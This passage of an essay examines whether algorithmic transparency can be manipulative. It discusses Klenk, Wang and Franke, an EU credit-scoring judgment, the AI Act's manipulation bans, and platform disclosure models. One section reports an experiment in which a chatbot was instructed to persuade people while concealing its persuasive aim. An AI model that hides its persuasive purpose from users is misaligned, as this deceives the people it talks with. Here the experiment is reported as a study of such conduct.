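Ulrik Franke raised this question about Wang's argument in 2022, before Klenk joined the debate. He reads Wang as a constructionist in the philosopher Ian Hacking's sense, someone who shows that something that seems inevitable need not have existed. Franke points out that, because values do not follow from facts alone, a reader can accept this about the norms of credit scoring without thinking that the norms are bad or that people would be better off without them.

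Franke explains when someone should care by borrowing the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of an act in equilibrium. An act is in equilibrium for a person if she would want to do it just as much after learning what caused that desire. Franke gives two examples with a credit card.

In one, a woman intends to buy something on credit. She believes this won't hurt her score, because the published criteria don't penalise some extra debt if she pays on time. She then learns that the criteria allow this because lenders profit from customers who borrow and pay interest. She may now prefer cash or a debit card, especially once she notices that paying upfront is cheaper. If so, her original intention was in disequilibrium.

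In the other example, she intends to pay her credit card bill on time because she knows the algorithm penalises late payment. She learns that it does so because lenders would go bankrupt if borrowers stopped repaying. If she thinks credit is useful and cannot survive without incentives to repay, she will probably still want to pay on time, in which case her intention is in equilibrium.

Franke concludes that it is rational for a person to care about transparency as manipulation to the extent that it leads her to do things that are in disequilibrium. People with different beliefs can therefore reasonably care to different degrees. He adds that nobody has time to examine the causes of every action and that civilisation depends on doing many things without thinking. Klenk accepts this and says that he and Wang need only assume that reflection is valuable in some contexts.

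The equilibrium test is least reliable in the cases that worry Wang most. A borrower who has come to see the scoring norms as natural and necessary will judge the causes of his behaviour by those same norms. The more the disclosure has shaped him, the more likely he is to endorse what he does even after learning why he does it. Franke also calls his answer limited, but on the grounds that people may keep changing what they want as they learn more, perhaps without ever settling.

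In his 2023 reply, Wang argues that the question is political, not a matter of individual choice. People need not reflect on every detail of their lives, but they should be able to when they want to. Someone who doesn't care how an algorithm affects her use of credit cards may care a great deal if algorithms manipulate her political views. Democracy needs this capacity for reflection, so society has a duty to build algorithmic systems that allow it to develop. Wang adds that people's contentment does not excuse an unjust system. Slavery in 19th-century America would have had to be abolished even if some slaves had been joyful and well treated, as some accounts portray them.

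This is a good answer to anyone who thinks manipulation is harmless as long as its targets don't mind. However, Franke questions whether a manipulative disclosure is wrong in the first place, while the injustice of slavery is not in doubt. Wang calls manipulation inherently immoral because it exploits people's vulnerabilities. Klenk can't use this reason, since his definition doesn't require exploitation. He welcomes Wang's concern for collective deliberation and says manipulation hinders deliberation, or at least doesn't reliably promote it. But plenty of innocent communication doesn't reliably promote deliberation either.

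#### Franke's warning about positive liberty

Franke discussed Klenk's view in *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024). The title refers to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who distinguished negative liberty (freedom from external constraints) from positive liberty (living in line with one's "higher self"). Klenk illustrates the distinction with an image from the philosopher Ian Carter, in which negative liberty depends on how many doors are open to a person and positive liberty on why she goes through them.

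Berlin saw value in positive liberty but thought it dangerous to promote. Those who promote it are more likely to make mistakes, because it is harder to tell what someone's higher self wants than whether a door is locked. Bad actors can also claim special insight into other people's true interests. State power is part of the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, critics of liberalism argue that the pursuit of liberty as self-realisation can require state intervention that liberals would not normally allow. For example, an official who believes that borrowers' better selves would live without debt might order lenders to write notices that discourage borrowing.

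Franke finds Wang's view more directly connected to positive liberty, since Wang fears that people will fail to act on their true interests. But he also sees an indirect connection in Klenk's view. To avoid manipulating people, a company has to aim to improve their ability to make decisions, which Franke takes to mean increasing their positive liberty. He urges caution because promoting positive liberty may be hard to reconcile with due process and the rule of law. As Klenk observes, Franke does not explain what such caution would require in practice.

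Klenk first replies that his view fits negative liberty better. Franke himself writes that a person who acts on information of sufficient quantity and quality seems to be free in the negative sense. Klenk argues that revealing reasons is part of that quality, because a statement is poor information if readers cannot relate it to their lives. In Carter's image, people have to know where the doors are before the doors are open to them in the relevant sense.

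This reply makes Klenk's ideal look less dangerous, but he cannot use it to object to manipulative disclosures that inform people well. Borrowers who receive a clear page have the same negative liberty whether the lender sent it to explain the score or only to win their trust. If the lender that wants only trust does something wrong, a loss of negative liberty cannot explain why. Klenk seems to want more than negative liberty, since later in the same reply he suggests that people who depend on one another to learn their options owe each other more than accurate information and non-interference.

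Klenk also replies that his ideal requires influencers to be guided by the aim of showing people their reasons, but doesn't dictate what anyone should believe or want. If the ideal involves positive liberty at all, it is a content-neutral kind that depends on how people form their desires. The indifference view therefore avoids Berlin's problem to the extent that content-neutral accounts do. The ideal would rule out the official who wants borrowers to give up debt, at least if he cares only about the result.

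The official could reply that he is merely showing borrowers the reasons they have. Whether this is true depends on what a reason is. According to Graff, some philosophers think people have reasons to do whatever they would want to do after rational deliberation, while others think some things count as reasons whatever people would want. On the second view, the official could insist that borrowers have a strong reason to avoid debt even if they would never agree. Revealing reasons to them would then involve the claim to superior insight that worried Berlin. Klenk leaves the precise nature and justification of his ideal open, so he hasn't ruled this out.

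Klenk adds that Franke's worry may apply to AI ethics in general, since values such as autonomy and justice are also hard to interpret and open to self-serving use. This suggests that the worry isn't specific to the indifference view, but it doesn't make the worry less serious.

#### What it costs to call manipulation permissible

Klenk's remaining reply is that calling a disclosure manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong. The indifference view is an account of what manipulation is, and some manipulation may be permissible all things considered. Klenk concludes that restricting manipulative transparency requires a further ethical argument. This requirement offers some protection against the moralising that Franke fears.

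The reply also makes the broad definition easier to accept, since Klenk can count the lender with the help line as a manipulator without condemning it. But the reply greatly weakens his warning about transparency. In the same article, he introduces manipulation as a "morally dubious" kind of influence and describes the risk of it as a dark side of transparency. If a disclosure can be manipulative and unobjectionable, readers need to know what makes the objectionable ones wrong. In the conclusion of the 2023 paper, Klenk says he has not discussed that question and leaves it to future work.

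Klenk gives some hints about the moral importance of manipulation when he writes that it is "bad enough" that manipulators lack the proper motivation, and worse if their influence harms vulnerable people. The remark about motivation criticizes the company, but it doesn't show that a borrower who received a clear and useful page has any complaint. The remark about harm could explain why borrowers have a complaint, but it makes vulnerability and effects central to the moral argument after Klenk removed them from the definition.

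One of Klenk's own examples also suggests that most of what makes manipulation important depends on what it does to people who are less than perfectly rational. He imagines omniscient, perfectly rational beings who always recognise their reasons, and says that manipulation would be much less of a problem among them because it would have no discernible effect.

Graff's account of risk could supply part of the missing argument, although neither philosopher combines the two views. A company that doesn't care whether its notices reveal reasons will choose a clear one only when clarity happens to serve its other aims. Over many notices, it will probably choose confusing or misleading ones more often than a company that wants to be understood. Indifference would then matter because it puts borrowers' autonomy at risk, even if a particular notice does them no harm. This argument needs evidence that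 indifferent companies produce worse disclosures. Klenk treats the link between indifference and failure to reveal reasons as an empirical question that, as far as he knows, nobody has explored in detail.

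## What the argument implies for disclosure rules

Klenk says little about regulation, mostly in a note on mixed motives. He suggests that regulation should encourage "robust motives to reveal reasons", which would still guide a company's choice of method if circumstances changed. Regulators could look for such motives by comparing how much the company's chosen method reveals to readers with how much the alternatives would have revealed. Klenk calls the suggestion tentative and proposes no law or penalty. He also doesn't argue that companies should have to disclose more, since his standard concerns only how they explain their algorithms. He allows that manipulation may be permissible, so a company's failure to meet the standard would not by itself justify a ban.

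Klenk advises designers to find out which ways of disclosing information reveal reasons to the people who will use a system. He recommends value sensitive design, a method for building the values of the people a technology affects into its design, which Dexe, Franke and colleagues had already used to explore transparency. He adds that designers who want to avoid manipulation need to know their readers' vulnerabilities. But a lender that only wants borrowers to trust its credit score could find that knowledge just as useful.

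Companies can choose between different means of disclosure. For *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) collected 210 labels, explanations and controls from the mobile apps of six social media platforms. Only 9% of the items about recommended posts appeared next to the post, compared with 36% of those about adverts. Users had to take five steps to reach a typical documentation page. The comparison shows that a more visible method exists, but a regulator would still have to find out why a platform didn't use it for recommendations. The reason might not be indifference, because platforms already have better-established systems for disclosing adverts.

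### Explaining an automated credit score

An EU case shows how Klenk's standard differs from a legal one. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court then asked the EU Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

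The Court ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The European Commission has proposed changes to the data protection law behind the ruling, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that these were still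 under negotiation.

Klenk wrote before the ruling, so this section applies his standard to a case he does not discuss. The Court considers whether the customer can understand and challenge the decision, while Klenk considers why the company chose its explanation. If a company sends her the whole formula, sincerely but wrongly believing that she can follow it, it breaks the law but does not manipulate her under Klenk's standard.

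Suppose instead that the company lists all the data it used, in plain language, and must choose one example of how different data would have changed the result. It could truthfully tell the customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer, or if her file had not contained a certain unpaid bill. The bill belongs to someone else with the same name, so mentioning it would prompt her to dispute the decision. The company gives everyone the address example because its records show that customers who receive it rarely complain. It may well have complied with the ruling, but on Klenk's view it has manipulated her.

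The Court also assumes that the customer reads the explanation alone. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that by withholding the formula the Court prevents experts from explaining it in terms consumers can understand. This matters for Klenk's standard too, because an adviser helping the customer may find many reasons in a formula that gives her none. A company that wants to reveal reasons might therefore send the customer a plain explanation and her adviser the formula.

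### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU AI Act regulates manipulation more directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

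Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. A 2026 amendment left both bans in place and added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*. One of the new prohibitions concerns AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

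The European Commission's guidelines on the bans are closer to Wang's account of manipulation than to Klenk's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The influence need not be hidden, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding.

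The Act and Klenk's definition therefore cover different cases. Suppose a lender's chatbot explains credit scores in whatever way leads to the fewest complaints, and borrowers understand it well and lose nothing. Klenk would call this manipulation, but the Act doesn't ban it, because it doesn't impair anyone's decision or cause significant harm. If another lender builds a chatbot to inform borrowers, but its explanations mislead poor borrowers into ruinous loans, the ban might apply even though the lender didn't intend to manipulate anyone. The guidelines make an exception if the result is incidental and the company took appropriate precautions. On Klenk's narrow reading, the second lender has not manipulated anyone. A printed brochure about a credit score would probably fall outside the ban whatever its purpose, since the ban concerns techniques that an AI system uses.

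The requirement of significant harm gives a reason to prohibit some manipulation and tolerate the rest, which Klenk's definition does not. But the guidelines also treat transparency as a sign of lawful persuasion. If an AI system appeals to emotions but is transparent and gives accurate information, it falls outside the ban. On Klenk's view, an inspector who finds an accurate notice still doesn't know whether the company is manipulating its readers.

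### Does disclosure help people?

Some disclosures do change how people respond to an algorithm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, recruited 1,500 UK adults in July 2026 and gave each one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated the proposal, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. In every conversation, the chatbot had the same instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Only what participants saw on the survey page varied.

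| What participants saw | Participants | Average shift towards the proposal (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The label on its own made practically no difference, probably because it told people nothing new. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. The longer disclosure told them what the chatbot was trying to do and that it had instructions to hide this. The contrast supports Klenk's point that true information about an algorithm may give people no reason to think or act differently. It also matters for current law, because since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required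 providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not what the system's purpose is.

But a smaller shift does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Participants who knew the chatbot's purpose looked harder for flaws in its arguments, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not measure whether these participants judged the evidence more accurately. Some may have dismissed good arguments because they distrusted the source. The researchers also chose proposals on which people had been fairly easy to persuade in an earlier experiment, and participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before leaving, whereas in a real campaign they could leave sooner.

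Participants who saw the longer disclosure also rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. The chatbot's instructions were the same, so learning about its purpose may have changed their judgement, as one would expect if people think of manipulation as Klenk does. But the disclosure also revealed the instruction to conceal that purpose, so people who think manipulation has to be hidden would have reacted the same way. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because participants learned of the purpose, the method and the concealment together.

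The researchers wrote these disclosures to test their effects. A real campaign would write its own, and might admit its purpose in a disarming tone because its tests showed that candour wins people over. The experiment doesn't show why companies choose a particular form of disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that a statement of purpose relies on what the deployer reports and can mislead, and they argue for making such statements binding and auditable.

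#### How a public rule can give a platform more control

*Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* uses a model to show that disclosure can also change the algorithm itself. An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. A familiar product is worth $60 to a shopper. A new product suits 40 shoppers in 100, and is worth $100 to those it suits and nothing to the rest. The platform knows which shoppers it suits but earns a commission only on the new product. Each shopper first sees the product the platform features, and looking at the other one costs her $10 in time and effort.

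If the rule for featuring products is secret, the platform does best by featuring the new product to everyone. A shopper who sees it first then learns nothing about whether it suits her. Unless she can tell from the reviews, she moves on to the familiar product, because she expects $50 from doing that and $40 from buying the new one.

If the rule is public, the platform can feature the new product to all 40 shoppers it suits and to only 39 of the other 60. A shopper who sees the new product first knows that it suits 40 of the 79 shoppers who see it first. She expects about $51 from it, so she buys it and stops searching. The platform couldn't do this with a secret rule, because shoppers would expect the platform to go back to featuring the new product to everyone.

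Shoppers gain in this example because the product they see first is more likely to suit them. But if the new product suits fewer people, the platform may feature the familiar one mainly to shoppers who would prefer the new one. A shopper who sees the familiar product then has reason to keep looking. Shoppers without time to look further buy the featured product anyway, so they more often end up with the wrong one and are worse off than under secrecy.

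If the platform chooses its rule only for the effect on sales, Klenk would call the ranking manipulative in both cases, even the one where shoppers gain. But his claim about manipulative transparency is about choosing between ways to explain a rule, which the model doesn't include. The model assumes that shoppers fully understand the public rule and that the platform wants only profit. It adds a reason for regulators to look at how a company changes its algorithm after a disclosure rule takes effect, as well as at the wording of the disclosure.

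### Disclosure to regulators and disclosure for sale

In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), the data scientist Eli Talbert distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which shows the decision criteria to the people the system evaluates. Talbert thinks operational transparency is risky when people have strong incentives to game the system, can work out how their data affect its decisions, and can improve their results without improving what the system is supposed to measure. Credit scoring meets all three conditions, since an industry helps people raise their scores without making them more creditworthy. Talbert recommends that regulators rely on audit transparency in such cases.

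This advice is hard to reconcile with the EU ruling on credit scores. If a company tells a refused customer which changes in her data would have led to a different result, it also tells her how to game the score. Talbert accepts that people find it harder to challenge decisions without such details, but still wants them to know that an algorithm was involved, what kinds of information it used and how to seek redress. The article gives no figures on how much gaming costs lenders, so it doesn't show how much detail lenders should leave out.

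Audits could help a regulator apply Klenk's standard by letting it see a company's records of how the company chose a notice, which borrowers never see. But the regulator would have to ask for more than The Regulatory Review article proposes, since a scoring system's design and training data don't explain a notice's wording. Deliberate omissions also make the standard harder to apply. A lender that leaves out details to prevent borrowers from gaming the scoring system has chosen those omissions for their effect on borrowers. Even if the lender wrote the rest of the notice to inform them, Klenk's test for mixed motives doesn't clearly settle whether the notice is manipulative.

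Companies may also have a financial motive for leaving details out. In *From threat to opportunity*, Sax and Wang (2025) describe firms that sell customers help with gaming the firms' own algorithms. FICO's myFICO service charges $19.95 for a report based on one credit bureau's data and $59.85 for all three. The report breaks down the score, with payment history counting for 35% and amounts owed for 30%, and includes a simulator that estimates how 24 actions, such as applying for a mortgage, would affect it. In 2020 the dating app Tinder announced a similar service, Concierge, in which staff would help users improve their profiles for $20 to $50 a month, but it never launched in that form.

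Sax and Wang argue that a firm with such a service has an incentive to keep its algorithm obscure, because nobody would pay for help with a system they already understood. The firm can also disclose whatever helps to sell the service and leave out possible bias. This argument about incentives rests on two examples, one of which never reached the market as announced, and it doesn't establish why FICO explains its score as it does. The simulator may even reveal reasons rather well, since it can show a borrower whether applying for a mortgage now is likely to lower her score.

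The paid service would still help a regulator compare FICO's chosen means of disclosure with the alternatives, because it shows that FICO can explain a score in more detail than its free brochure does. If FICO keeps the brochure vague so that readers will buy reports, it manipulates them on Klenk's definition. But FICO might instead charge for the reports because personal explanations cost money to produce, and the regulator would see the same difference between the brochure and the report in either case.
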